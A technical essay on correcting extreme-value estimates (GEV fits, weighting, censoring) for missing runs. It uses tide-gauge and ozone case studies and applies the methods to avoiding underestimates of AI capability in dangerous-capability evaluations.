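In their first example, Simpson and Northrop deleted a random half of the raw data from the 50 blocks of 365 exponential values described earlier. The location estimate fell from 5.87 to 5.12 when they ignored the loss, and the adjustment brought it back to 5.69. The shape estimate stayed at 0.15 throughout.

The fit to the complete data gives a hundred-block return level of 11.4, while the exact value is 10.5. The fit adjusted for the lost runs also gives 11.4, so it recovers the complete-data estimate, including its error. Ignoring the loss gives 10.3, which is closer to the exact value only by luck.

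An error in a single sample could come from bias or chance, so Simpson and Northrop also ran a simulation with 10,000 repetitions for each of four distributions. Each repetition had 50 blocks of 90 values, and each block lost a random 0 to 20% of its values, about 10% on average. The table gives the errors in the estimated hundred-block return level for exponential data, where the true level is about 9.1. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

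| Method | Mean error | Median error | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.025 | −0.119 | 1.190 | 95.0% |
| Adjustment | 0.037 | −0.101 | 1.250 | 94.8% |
| Ignoring the losses | −0.090 | −0.217 | 1.184 | 94.6% |
| Discarding blocks with over 10% missing | 0.124 | −0.319 | 2.349 | 94.6% |

The adjustment gave results close to those from the complete data on every measure, while two weighted estimators in the same comparison left more bias in most cases. Discarding was much worse, removing about half the blocks and nearly doubling the spread. For heavy-tailed data, its standard deviation was 313, against 43 for the adjustment, and in a few dozen repetitions the fitting procedure found no solution.

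Ignoring the losses matters less than the comparison of biases suggests. The bias of −0.090 is about 1% of the true level and less than a tenth of the standard deviation, and the confidence intervals were almost as reliable as with the adjustment. For all four distributions, ignoring the losses gave a slightly lower root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread, than adjusting for them did (1.188 against 1.250 for exponential data). With 50 blocks and a tenth of the data missing, random error is much larger than the bias.

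There are still reasons to adjust. Adding blocks reduces the random error but not the bias, which grows with the share of missing runs. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating is also worse than overestimating. No block in this simulation lost more than a fifth of its values, so the results do not cover blocks that lose nearly everything.

### How two thin years created a false upper limit

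Two case studies in the same paper show how much the distribution of losses matters. A tide gauge at Brest in France recorded sea surges from 1846 to 2007, with about 9% of the data missing. Of the 162 years, 113 were complete and four had more than half their days missing. The adjustment raised the estimate of the hundred-year surge from 104.2 to 104.5 centimetres, which is trivial compared with the confidence interval of 96 to 120 centimetres.

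The second case concerns ozone levels in Plymouth, England, from 1998 to 2024. About 10% of the data were missing too, but the record covers only 27 years, and the monitor has readings for just 105 days of 2001 and 50 days of 2006. Those two years also have the lowest recorded maxima. The table shows how the treatment of missing days changed the fit, with ozone in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Treatment | Location | Scale | Shape | Hundred-year level (95% interval) |
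|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, all years | 128.8 | 18.8 | 0.00 | 216 (181–370) |
| Losses ignored, all years | 126.5 | 25.5 | −0.28 | 192 (179–255) |
| Losses ignored, 2001 and 2006 removed | 128.6 | 17.8 | 0.04 | 217 (180–658) |

With a shape parameter of −0.28, the distribution has an upper limit of about 218 (μ − σ/ξ). The adjusted fit has no upper limit, and under it ozone would exceed 218 about once in 110 years. The limit is an artefact of the gaps in the data, because it disappears if the analyst either adjusts for them or removes the two years with sparse data.

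Simpson and Northrop attribute the change to very low maxima, which raise the estimated scale and lower the estimated shape. Under the adjusted distribution for a complete year, a maximum as low as the one for 2006 would occur about once in 30,000 years. To fit two such values among 27, the unadjusted model lengthens the lower tail of the GEV curve, which shortens the upper tail. The adjusted model gives a maximum that low a probability of about one in four in a year with only 50 days of data, so it can fit these values without lengthening the lower tail.

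The evidence is limited because the shape estimates have standard errors of about 0.15, so a difference of 0.28 is less than two standard errors, and because no one knows the true hundred-year level. The adjustment's stability is a stronger argument for it. When Simpson and Northrop removed 2001 and 2006, the adjusted hundred-year level moved from 216 to 219, while the unadjusted one rose from 192 to 217. An evaluator can run the same check by refitting without the blocks that lost most of their runs.

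An AI evaluation could easily reproduce the Plymouth pattern. If a provider's outage left two of 27 blocks with only three surviving runs each, the maxima of those two blocks would probably be among the lowest. A fit that doesn't adjust for the missing runs may then produce an upper limit on what the model can do because of those low maxima.

### Why a false upper limit is the dangerous error

A false upper limit in a fitted tail makes scores above it look impossible, whereas most other errors only make high scores look rarer or more common than they are. Suppose the ozone figures were capability scores and a model became dangerous at 220. The adjusted fit would give a 0.8% chance that the best run in a block reaches that level, and a 54% chance that at least one of a hundred blocks does. The unadjusted fit would give zero chance for any number of blocks, so an evaluator who relied on it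 would conclude that repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chance of reaching 220.

The false limit also looks more precise than it is, because the unadjusted interval for Plymouth is less than half as wide as the adjusted one. A reader comparing the two fits might well trust the wrong one. The unadjusted interval's upper end, 255, is above the estimated limit of 218 because the interval allows for other values of the shape. An evaluator who reports the whole interval is therefore less likely to mistake the limit for a fact.

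An estimate that is too high leads to unnecessary precautions, but further testing may reveal the mistake, whereas a false limit removes the reason for further testing. On a scale that ends at 100, a fitted limit of 100 would be harmless, but a limit of 85 would rule out scores above 85, which matter most.

Even with no lost runs, a negative shape parameter estimated from a few dozen maxima is poor evidence of a ceiling. According to *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024), temperatures in heatwaves in Russia, France and British Columbia exceeded the upper bounds of GEV distributions fitted to earlier data.

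### What breaks the adjustment

The formula uses only the number of missing runs, so it treats them as typical. If crashes always remove the best run of 20 and scores have an exponential tail, the maximum falls by σ on average. The adjustment adds back only σ log(20/19), or about 5% of that loss. The evaluator cannot tell that this has happened, because a block with 19 surviving runs looks the same whichever run crashed.

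Dependence between runs causes an error in the other direction. Simpson and Northrop simulated a series in which neighbouring values tend to be high together. Ignoring the gaps made the location estimate 0.058 lower than the estimate from the complete data, while the adjustment made it 0.050 higher. Losing a value that resembles its surviving neighbours removes little information, but the adjustment counts it as a full independent attempt. Agent runs that share a memory file or a cached plan could cause the same error, which is cautious for a capability estimate because it overstates capability.

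Blocks that mix easy and hard tasks are safe only if every task loses the same share of its runs. In a hypothetical block with ten runs of an easy task and ten of a hard one, the maximum comes from the easy runs. If an outage removes the hard runs, the observed maximum is still the true one, but the adjustment makes an allowance of 5.5 points (with a scale of 8 and a shape of 0) because half the runs are missing. If the outage removes the easy runs instead, the allowance is the same, but the maximum may fall by 30 points. Simpson and Northrop describe the same problem with seasons. The model is wrong if gaps are more common in the season with the highest values, and they suggest analysing that season separately. An evaluator with enough runs can likewise fit each task separately.

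Newer functions in the software partly handle uneven gaps. Northrop and Simpson replace nᵢ/n with an estimate of how much a particular pattern of gaps lowers the maximum. They delete the same positions from other blocks and measure how far those blocks' maxima fall. They designed this for time series, where a position in the block can stand for a time of year. In an evaluation, it could stand for a task, provided that every block lists the tasks in the same order. If the gaps fell on hard tasks, deleting those tasks from the other blocks would hardly change their maxima, and the correction would rightly be small. However, the software's estimate cannot drop below nᵢ/n, so it would still correct too little when the missing runs belong to the tasks that usually produce the highest scores.

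## What does weighting correct?

Statisticians use weights to correct for missing data in two ways. The first gives less weight to block maxima that are probably too low. Like the adjustment for the number of surviving runs, it mainly corrects for how many runs are missing. The second gives more weight to surviving runs that resemble the lost ones, so it can also correct for what kind of runs are missing, if the log records what kind they were.

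### Weighting block maxima

McVittie and Murphy released a weighted version of the GEV likelihood in June 2025 and revised the paper in August. An ordinary fit maximises Σ log g(mᵢ), where g is the GEV density and mᵢ the observed maximum of block i. The weighted fit maximises

Σ wᵢ log g(mᵢ),

where wᵢ is an estimate of the chance that the observed maximum is also the true one. McVittie and Murphy propose two such estimates:

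- The count-based weight is nᵢ/n, the share of the block's runs that survived. If losses are random, this is the chance that the best run is among the survivors.
- The score-based weight is F̂(mᵢ)^(n − nᵢ), where F̂(x) is the share of all surviving scores, from every block, that are x or less. If lost runs are like surviving ones, this is the chance that none of the n − nᵢ lost runs beat the best survivor.

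If a block of 20 runs has lost two, its count-based weight is 0.9 whatever the scores. Its score-based weight is 0.98 if the best surviving run is at the 99th percentile of single-run scores, but only 0.64 if it is at the 80th. Complete blocks have a weight of 1 under both schemes.

Weighting changes the fit only when the weights differ between blocks. Multiplying every block's log-likelihood by the same number does not change which parameters fit best, so if every block of 20 loses two runs, count-based weights give the same fit as ignoring the losses. The score-based weights still differ in that case, because they depend on the scores.

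When losses are MCAR, the score-based weight is much more effective than the count-based weight. If f is the density of single scores, the best of nᵢ survivors has density nᵢF(m)^(nᵢ−1)f(m). Multiplying by the weight F(m)^(n−nᵢ) gives nᵢF(m)^(n−1)f(m), which is nᵢ/n times the density of the maximum of a full block. Apart from errors in F̂, the score-based weights therefore cancel the downward shift, and each incomplete block counts as a fraction nᵢ/n of a complete one. The count-based weight only reduces the influence of incomplete blocks, whose maxima remain too low on average.

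### Simulated losses

McVittie and Murphy tested both weights on simulated data with all three types of loss. They measured error as the squared difference between the fitted distribution and a GEV distribution fitted to the complete data, averaged over percentiles and 1,000 repetitions. The published values are larger than the stated formula can produce, perhaps because it omits a factor of 1,000, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

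The table shows results for 100 blocks of 100 values, drawn from a fairly heavy-tailed t distribution. In the MNAR simulations, the lost values were always the highest in their block.

| Type of loss | Extent | No weights | Count-based | Score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 5% of values in a fifth of blocks | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| MCAR | 35% of values in 80% of blocks | 9.5 | 7.7 | 0.60 |
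| MAR | 5% of all values | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| MAR | 25% of all values | 9.1 | 3.8 | 0.47 |
| MNAR | 5% of values in a fifth of blocks | 13.7 | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| MNAR | 35% of values in a fifth of blocks | 27.7 | 16.8 | 0.34 |
| MNAR | 5% of values in 80% of blocks | 183 | 179 | 167 |

The score-based weight had the lowest error of the three likelihood methods in every scenario. The count-based weight helped least when most blocks had lost a similar share of their values, because its weights were then nearly equal.

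McVittie and Murphy also weighted a moment-based estimator, which fits the curve by matching averages calculated from the maxima instead of maximising a likelihood. The weights generally made this estimator worse under MCAR and MAR. For example, with 35% of values lost at random in a fifth of 100 blocks, weighting raised its error from 1.6 to 6.9. McVittie and Murphy therefore recommend the likelihood method with score-based weights.

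### Why heavier losses gave better results

In the MNAR results with a fifth of the blocks affected, score-based weighting oddly removed a larger share of the error when those blocks had lost more of their values: 40% when they had lost 5%, and 99% when they had lost 35%. McVittie and Murphy attribute the weight's success to its more accurate estimate of the chance that a block's true maximum is missing. That cannot be the whole explanation under MNAR, because every affected block had lost its true maximum and the correct weight was zero.

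Weighting almost completely removes blocks with heavy losses from the fit. In a simulation where a fifth of the blocks are affected, if a block of 100 loses its five highest values, its best survivor is at about the 95th percentile of all surviving values, so its weight is roughly 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If the block loses its 35 highest values, the best survivor is only at about the 69th percentile, and the weight is 0.69³⁵, or about two in a million.

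The last column of the next table extends this rough calculation to the other MNAR scenarios by giving the share of the total weight that the affected blocks still have. The errors in the table come from McVittie and Murphy and are again for 100 blocks.

| Blocks affected | Values lost in them | Error without weights | Error with score-based weights | Affected blocks' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
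| 20% | 5% | 13.7 | 8.2 | 16% |
| 20% | 20% | 24.3 | 0.92 | under 1% |
| 20% | 35% | 27.7 | 0.34 | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 83.5 | 63.2 | 45% |
| 50% | 20% | 140.5 | 8.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 35% | 149.8 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 183.3 | 166.8 | 78% |
| 80% | 20% | 257.4 | 143.4 | 50% |
| 80% | 35% | 269.3 | 15.3 | 5% |

The error closely tracks the affected blocks' share of the total weight. When 80% of blocks are affected and lose 20% of their values, those blocks have about half of the total weight, and the error is 143.4. An unweighted fit with half the blocks affected has nearly the same error, 140.5. When 80% of blocks are affected but lose only 5% of their values, they keep nearly all their weight, so weighting hardly changes the error.

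Adding blocks provides another check on how much of the error is bias. In the last row, the error falls from 54.5 with 25 blocks to 15.3 with 100, as expected if much of it comes from having few complete blocks to fit. With 80% affected and 5% lost, the error falls only from 172.5 to 166.8, so most of it is bias that more data would not remove.

Under MNAR, the method worked by automatically discarding incomplete blocks. This gave good results because the simulation chose the affected blocks at random, so the complete blocks were a fair sample of all blocks.

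### When the complete blocks are the weak ones

A block may be complete because it contained no strong runs. Suppose that in one run out of 50, an agent takes an ambitious approach that would score 90 but always runs out of memory and crashes. Ordinary runs never crash and never score above 70. In blocks of 20, about 67% contain no ambitious run, so they are complete and their true maxima are at most 70. The other 33% have a true maximum of 90, and all are incomplete.

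Giving the complete blocks more weight cannot correct this, because none of them contains a strong run. The weights also don't reveal the problem. A block that has lost one run and has a typical observed maximum gets a score-based weight of about 0.97, so the weighted fit is almost the same as the unweighted one. McVittie and Murphy's MNAR simulation selected blocks at random and then removed the highest values within them, whereas in this example the strong runs determine which blocks are incomplete.

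Complete blocks can also be unrepresentative because tasks differ. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which studies how to score agents' confidence, found that using only completed runs left out "a large, structurally harder subset" of the benchmark. If each block holds runs of a single task, using only the complete blocks of such a log would base the estimate of worst-case capability mainly on the easier tasks.

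The August 2025 version of McVittie and Murphy's paper discusses why it is hard to prove in general that the weighted estimates approach the correct values as data accumulate. The distribution of an observed maximum depends on how values went missing, so a proof would have to specify how that happened. Existing theory also assumes fixed weights, but these depend on the data.

### An independent comparison

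Simpson and Northrop tested both weights alongside their survivor-count adjustment in an MCAR simulation in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*. For exponential data, ignoring the losses made the location estimate 0.113 lower on average than the estimate from the complete data. Count-based weighting only reduced this gap to 0.108, as expected when all the weights lie between 0.8 and 1. Score-based weighting made the estimate 0.003 higher on average than the complete-data estimate, and the survivor-count adjustment made it 0.002 lower.

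The score-based method was less accurate for return levels because it slightly underestimated the shape, by 0.012 on average. The table gives the median error in the hundred-block return level for exponential data and for a very heavy-tailed t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

| Method | Exponential | Heavy-tailed t |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | −0.119 | −1.5 |
| Survivor-count adjustment | −0.101 | −1.1 |
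| Score-based weights | −0.187 | −3.4 |
| Count-based weights | −0.214 | −4.8 |
| Ignoring the losses | −0.217 | −4.8 |

Score-based weighting had less bias than ignoring the losses but more than the adjustment. Its estimates varied slightly less than the adjustment's, so its root mean squared error for exponential data was slightly lower (1.189 against 1.250). The comparison does not cover MAR or MNAR losses, which matter more for evaluation logs.

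There is some doubt about which score-based weight Simpson and Northrop tested. Their paper defines F̂ as the empirical distribution of the block maxima, whereas McVittie and Murphy use all the surviving values. The help page for their software function, *gev_weighted*, and the October 2026 version of Northrop and Simpson's manual give the same definition.

Taken literally, this would be a different estimator. If a block of 90 has lost nine values and its observed maximum is the median of all the block maxima, the original weight is about 0.93. Using the distribution of block maxima instead gives a weight of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

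The published results do not fit the literal definition of score-based weighting. Under that definition, the 50 blocks would have had a total weight of only about ten complete blocks, and the estimates would have varied widely. Discarding blocks with more than 10% missing kept about 25 blocks, and the differences between its location estimates and those from the complete data had a standard deviation of 0.178. For score-based weighting, that standard deviation was 0.065, the same as for the adjustment. The worked example on the help page is also hard to reconcile with the definition. The location has a standard error of 0.202 with score-based weights, 0.205 with count-based weights and 0.177 with no missing data, so the score-based fit can hardly have ignored most blocks.

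The software may therefore have calculated something close to the original weight, in which case the comparison is still informative. For example, it may have raised the distribution of block maxima to the power of the share of lost values, (n − nᵢ)/n, instead of their number. Because the distribution of a full block's maximum is approximately F(x)ⁿ, this gives nearly the original weight, which is again 0.93 in the example above. Users can check this because the function returns the weights it used.

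### The Saint John estimates

McVittie and Murphy applied their methods to hourly water levels from three tide gauges in eastern Canada, after subtracting the regular tides. At Saint John, 60 of the 83 years from 1941 to 2023 had gaps, and those years were missing an average of 12% of their values. The table gives the estimated hundred-year surge in metres at each gauge, with standard errors in brackets.

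| Method | Saint John | Yarmouth | Port-aux-Basques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the losses | 3.06 (0.82) | 1.37 (0.23) | 1.00 (0.07) |
| Count-based weights | 3.14 (0.86) | 1.25 (0.16) | 1.00 (0.07) |
| Score-based weights | 4.51 (1.96) | 1.57 (0.33) | 1.01 (0.07) |
| Complete years only | 4.76 | 1.71 | 1.24 |

At all three gauges, score-based weighting moved the estimate towards the one from complete years only, as in the MNAR simulations. At Saint John it moved the estimate most of the way. If the gauge tended to fail during storms and the complete years were otherwise typical, the higher figure is closer to the truth. But the complete years may also have been unusually stormy by chance, since there were only 23 of them at Saint John, 14 at Yarmouth and eight at Port-aux-Basques. When McVittie and Murphy resampled the complete years to estimate standard errors, they got values from 10¹⁵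 to 10⁴³ metres, so we can conclude little from a maximum likelihood fit to so few years.

Even the increase at Saint John, 1.46 metres, is smaller than the weighted estimate's standard error. The unweighted return levels there imply a heavy tail, with a shape parameter of about 0.4, so a single exceptional year could have a large effect. The year with the highest recorded surge always keeps a weight of 1, because no surviving value exceeds it, and its influence grows as the weights of other years fall. The score-based formula also treats every lost hour as a separate chance of a higher surge. Since surges last for several hours, the weights of incomplete years are probably too low.

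The fitting method also mattered. With the same score-based weights, the moment-based estimator gave 6.08 metres for Saint John, compared with 3.23 metres without weights.

McVittie and Murphy also report fits that exclude years with 10% or more of their values missing. At all three gauges, the likelihood estimates from these fits equal those from the full set of years, to the precision reported. Removing years should have changed the estimates at least slightly, so these point estimates may have been copied by mistake. They are therefore poor evidence that excluding these years makes no difference.

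### Weighting individual runs

Inverse probability weighting works on individual runs. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* explains that the method analyses only the complete cases but weights them to represent the whole sample. In an evaluation, each surviving run gets a weight of 1 divided by the estimated chance that a run with the same record survives. If a quarter of such runs survive, each survivor counts as four runs.

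In an invented example, an agent makes a short plan in 60 of 100 runs and a long plan in the other 40. Runs with short plans finish 90% of the time, and 5% of those that finish score above a dangerous threshold. Runs with long plans finish only 25% of the time, but 30% of those that finish score above the threshold. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Plan | Runs started | Runs finished | Finished above threshold | Weight per run | Weighted number above threshold |
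|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 54 | 2.7 | 1.11 | 3 |
| Long | 40 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 5.7 | – | 15 |

Without weights, the estimated rate is 5.7 out of 64, or 8.9%. With weights, it is 15 out of 100. The weighted rate is correct if the lost runs would have scored like finished runs with the same type of plan.

The difference is larger for block maxima. In blocks of ten runs from this agent, 44% of the observed maxima exceed the threshold. Correcting for the number of lost runs, which treats each one as a typical finished run, raises the estimate to 1 − 0.911¹⁰, or 61%. Weighting by plan raises it to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. An evaluator who allowed only for the number of lost runs would therefore make about half of the necessary correction, 17 of the 36 percentage points.

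Weighting the blocks would not supply the other half. Blocks with many long plans lose the most runs, so McVittie and Murphy's count-based weights would give those blocks less influence, even though they are the most likely to contain a strong run. Even a large set of complete blocks would give only 61%, because 16% of the runs in complete blocks have long plans, compared with 40% of all runs.

An evaluator can use the same weights for any score x. The weighted estimate of F(x) is the total weight of surviving runs that score x or less, divided by the total weight of all surviving runs. Raising this estimate to the power n gives the estimated distribution of the block maximum within the range of observed scores.

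Going beyond that range requires a fitted tail. The evaluator could draw runs at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, group them into full blocks and fit a GEV distribution to the block maxima, but would need to test this method by simulation first. Each long-plan run has 4% of the total weight in the example, so the highest-scoring one would appear in about a third of the new blocks and be the maximum of each. These repeated maxima would make the fitted shape unreliable and the usual standard errors far too small.

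### What the weights need

The 15% figure holds only if the losses are MAR given the type of plan and some runs with each type of plan survive. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, lists both conditions for recovering information lost to selection. It also requires that the probability of observation be known or estimable, so the log must record the plans of lost runs too.

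If the first condition fails, weighting may correct very little. Suppose 12 of the 40 long plans would have exceeded the threshold, as before, but only one of these finishes, along with nine of the other 28. The finishing rate for long plans is still 25%, so the weights do not change. The unweighted rate is now 5.8% and the weighted rate 7%, while the true rate is still 15%. The log would look the same if long plans were simply less successful.

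Weighting showed a similar shortfall in a real evaluation where the correct figure was known. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined the bias from measuring the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning only on problems that the model solved. The rate across all problems was 50.7%. Estimates of this rate from the solved problems alone used weights based on the number of reasoning steps that the test could alter. Weights from a smooth model of the chance of a correct answer gave 56.4%, which removed 23% of the bias. Calculating that chance separately for each number of steps gave 55.5% and removed 34%.

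The remaining bias probably arose because solved and unsolved problems differed in faithfulness even when they had the same number of steps. Extreme weights do not explain it, because the largest weight was only 3.83. An evaluator who weights runs by one convenient variable, such as their length, could have the same problem.

The second condition, which statisticians call positivity, can fail even when the log fully explains the losses. *Beyond survivorship bias* gives the example of a chemical warning sign that makes researchers exclude every compound that has it. The recorded sign explains the exclusions, but no compound with that sign remains to represent the excluded ones. Likewise, if every run with a certain kind of plan crashes, the weight would be 1/0, and the evaluator needs assumptions or evidence from outside the log.

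### Large weights in the tail

Weighting is also unreliable when the chance of survival is just above zero, because a few runs then determine the estimate. In the example, three of the ten finished long plans exceed the threshold on average. If only two do, the weighted rate falls from 15% to 11%, and the chance that a block of ten exceeds the threshold falls from 80% to 69%. If four do, these figures rise to 19% and 88%.

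If only one of the 40 long plans finishes, its weight is 40. The estimated rate is then 43% if that run exceeds the threshold and 3% if it does not. The estimated chance that at least one run in a block of ten exceeds the threshold is then either 99.6% or 26%, and neither is close to the true 80%.

A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. In the original example, the 64 finished runs have an effective sample size of 44. This figure describes an average over all runs, but estimates of high scores depend mainly on the few long-plan runs that finish. An evaluator should therefore also calculate it for the runs above the threshold, where it is only about four.

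Large samples do not always prevent the problem. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* used inverse probability weighting to study patients tested for respiratory viruses, only some of whom also had certain blood markers measured. For one heart marker, CK-MB, the largest weight was 35.7, and the 4,608 measured episodes had an effective sample size of 1,363. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 8.0% to 11.1%.

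Analysts often cap extreme weights to make the estimate more stable. In that study, capping the weights at their 1st and 99th percentiles lowered the CK-MB estimate to 8.6%, which undid about 80% of the correction. For another marker, BNP, weighting raised the estimate from 9.3% to 10.9%, but capping the weights lowered it to 8.5%, below the unweighted estimate. Of the 626 episodes with an estimated chance of measurement below 1%, only three had a measurement.

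In a capability evaluation, capping would reduce the weight of the surviving runs that represent the types most often lost. If these are also the strongest runs, capping lowers the estimated maximum. In the example, a cap of 2 would reduce the weighted rate from 15% to 11%, the same effect as losing one of the three strong long-plan runs. An evaluator who caps the weights should therefore also report the uncapped estimate and the number of surviving runs of each type. More long-plan runs would be a better remedy, because they add new scores, whereas weighting counts the same few several times.

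## Can an unfinished run be treated as a lower bound?

Weighting uses only the scores of surviving runs, but lost runs and incomplete blocks also provide some information. If the highest surviving score in a block is 64, the block's true maximum is at least 64, whatever the lost runs would have scored. Likewise, an agent that has completed six steps of an attack when its time runs out would have completed at least six with more time. Statisticians call a value right-censored when they know only a lower bound for it. The standard methods for censored data come from survival analysis, which is used to estimate how long patients live or machines last when some are still alive or working at the end of a study.

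The bound on a block always holds, but the bound on a run holds only if its score cannot fall as the run continues. How much either bound improves an estimate of worst-case capability depends on why the runs were lost.

### When a partial score is a lower bound

The number of completed attack steps can only rise, provided the grader never withdraws credit for a step, but many other scores can fall. An agent that is speeding up a program may break it in the last hour, and an edit that fixes one test may make two others fail. A score with a penalty for time or tokens falls whenever the agent makes no progress. An evaluator can avoid this problem by saving the agent's work at regular intervals, grading every version and keeping the highest grade. This measures the best state the agent reached instead of the one it submitted, which is appropriate for modelling an attacker who can recognise a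 success and stop.

Partial scores help little on pass-or-fail tasks. A timed-out run that passes when graded, as 11.8% did in *Benchmarks as Software*, already has the highest possible score. A timed-out run that fails gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for every run.

With graded scores, a partial score changes the chance that a block has lost its true maximum. Let m be the best finished score in a block, p the partial score of a timed-out run, and F the distribution of final scores. If the timed-out run would have ended like other runs that score at least p, the chance that it would have finished at m or below is

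[F(m) − F(p)] / [1 − F(p)].

Suppose m is at the 95th percentile of single-run scores. A crashed run with no partial score had a 5% chance of beating it. For a timed-out run, the chance is 10% if its partial score was already at the median and 50% if it was at the 90th percentile. If the partial score is higher than m, then m is below the true maximum, and the partial score is a better lower bound.

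### Hard, soft and iterative censoring

McVittie and Murphy worked out censored likelihoods for blocks in *Estimating Extreme Wave Surges in the Presence of Missing Data*, which appeared in the journal *Environmetrics* in 2025. Let G be the GEV distribution of a full block's maximum, g its density and mᵢ the observed maximum of block i. Let δᵢ be 1 if mᵢ is the true maximum and 0 if a lost run would have beaten it. The log-likelihood is

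Σ {δᵢ log g(mᵢ) + (1 − δᵢ) log[1 − G(mᵢ)]}.

The first term favours parameters that make a maximum of exactly mᵢ likely. The second favours parameters that make a maximum above mᵢ likely. A complete block has δᵢ = 1, but for an incomplete block δᵢ is usually unknown. McVittie and Murphy propose four ways to fill it in:

- **Hard censoring** sets δᵢ to 0 for every incomplete block. It assumes that each of these blocks lost its best run.
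- **Soft censoring by count** uses the count-based weight nᵢ/n, the share of runs that survived.
- **Soft censoring by score** uses the score-based weight F̂(mᵢ)^(n − nᵢ), where F̂ is the distribution of all surviving scores.
- **The iterative version** uses G(mᵢ) itself, through an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the GEV parameters, calculates G(mᵢ) for each incomplete block, refits the parameters with those values, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

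McVittie and Murphy call the two soft versions "unconditional" and "conditional". Soft censoring assigns the remaining probability to the second term, whereas weighting only reduces a block's influence.

The next table applies the four rules to the invented task with location 60, scale 8 and shape 0. A block of 20 runs has an observed maximum of 64, slightly above the median for a full block. Each cell gives the chance that 64 is the true maximum.

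| Method | Two runs lost | Ten runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, by count | 90% | 50% |
| Soft, by score | 94% | 74% |
| Iterative | 55% | 55% |

The iterative version gives the same answer in both columns because G(mᵢ) does not depend on how many runs are missing. G(mᵢ) is the chance that 20 new runs would all score 64 or less, but only two or ten runs are unknown. If runs are lost at random, the iterative version therefore overestimates the chance that a better run is missing, especially when only a few of the block's runs are missing.

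All four methods also assume, through the second term, that when a better run is missing, the true maximum is distributed like any full-block maximum above mᵢ. Suppose a block lost one run at random, and that run would have been its best. With an exponential tail, it would have beaten the best survivor by 8 points on average. If the observed maximum is at the tenth percentile of full-block maxima, the second term implies an average excess of about 13 points. The survivor-count adjustment in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* avoids this error under random loss because it models the observed maximum directly.

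### Simulations with random losses

To compare the methods, McVittie and Murphy simulated data, removed some values and estimated the return level for 50 blocks. The table gives their average estimates over 1,000 samples, each with 100 blocks of 100 exponential values. The true level is about 8.5. In the MNAR simulations, the removed values were always the highest in their block.

| Type of loss | Extent | Losses ignored | Hard | Soft, by count | Soft, by score | Iterative |
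|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 5% of values in 20% of blocks | 8.48 | 9.59 | 8.52 | 8.49 | 8.69 |
| MCAR | 5% of values in 80% of blocks | 8.46 | 341 | 8.64 | 8.52 | 9.81 |
| MCAR | 35% of values in 80% of blocks | 8.15 | 67 | 9.65 | 8.58 | 9.62 |
| MAR | 25% of all values | 8.08 | 526 | 8.93 | 8.52 | 10.10 |
| MNAR | 5% of values in 80% of blocks | 7.15 | 8.61 | 7.28 | 7.36 | 8.46 |
| MNAR | 20% of values in 50% of blocks | 23.8 | 8.45 | 17.1 | 8.17 | 8.45 |
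| MNAR | 20% of values in 80% of blocks | 8.71 | 8.45 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 8.37 |

Hard censoring greatly overestimated the return level whenever losses were random and affected many blocks. For a rough calculation of why, suppose a randomly chosen share c of the blocks lost only runs that would not have changed the block maximum. Hard censoring then treats a share c of the maxima at every score as too low. If S is the true chance that a block maximum exceeds some level, the fitted chance is approximately S^(1 − c), so the estimate for r blocks is approximately the true level for r^(1/(1 − c)) blocks.

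When 20% of blocks are incomplete, the estimate of the 50-block level actually corresponds to the 133-block level, which is 9.5, and the simulation averages were between 9.3 and 9.6. When half are incomplete, it corresponds to the 2,500-block level, which is 12.4, and the averages were between 12.4 and 14.3. When 80% are incomplete, it corresponds to the level for more than 300 million blocks. The error could easily be larger in an AI evaluation, because a 10% crash rate leaves fewer than 20% of 20-run blocks complete.

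Small samples made hard censoring even less stable. With 25 blocks, 80% of them incomplete and 5% of their values missing, the average estimate was 331,340 and the standard deviation was over ten million. A few absurd fits can produce such an average, but an evaluator with a single log cannot tell whether their fit is one of them. Hard censoring also gave a suspiciously high estimate on real data, putting the hundred-year surge at Saint John at 17.6 metres, compared with about 3 metres without any correction.

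Soft censoring by count worked reasonably well when few values were missing but overestimated when many were. It assigns every block with the same number of lost runs the same chance that its maximum is missing, even if the block's best surviving run scored so high that a lost run was unlikely to have beaten it.

Soft censoring by score had the least bias overall when values were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR). With 35% of values missing from 80% of blocks, it removed most of the bias caused by ignoring the missing values. But its estimates also varied more, so the root mean squared error was about 0.7 for both methods. The lower bias is still worth having in a test of dangerous capabilities.

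McVittie and Murphy found similar results for blocks of 50 values. Their table lists the true level as 8.52 there too, but the correct figure is 7.81. Compared with that figure, soft censoring by score was again nearly unbiased, averaging 7.87 when a quarter of the values were missing from 100 blocks.

The MAR results offer limited reassurance because the simulations do not cover losses like those in the example of short and long plans. The chance of losing a value depended on its position in the series, but position was unrelated to size, so lost and surviving values had the same distribution. Soft censoring by score would probably give estimates that are too low in that example, because F̂ contains too few runs of the kind that crash. The simulations also replaced any sample for which one of the methods failed to converge, so the averages leave out some of the hardest cases.

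### Simulations that removed the highest values

When the highest values were missing, the iterative version did best overall. Its average estimates for 100 blocks were between 8.3 and 8.5 in all nine MNAR settings. Estimates from hard censoring averaged between 8.4 and 8.7 but varied more in the most difficult settings.

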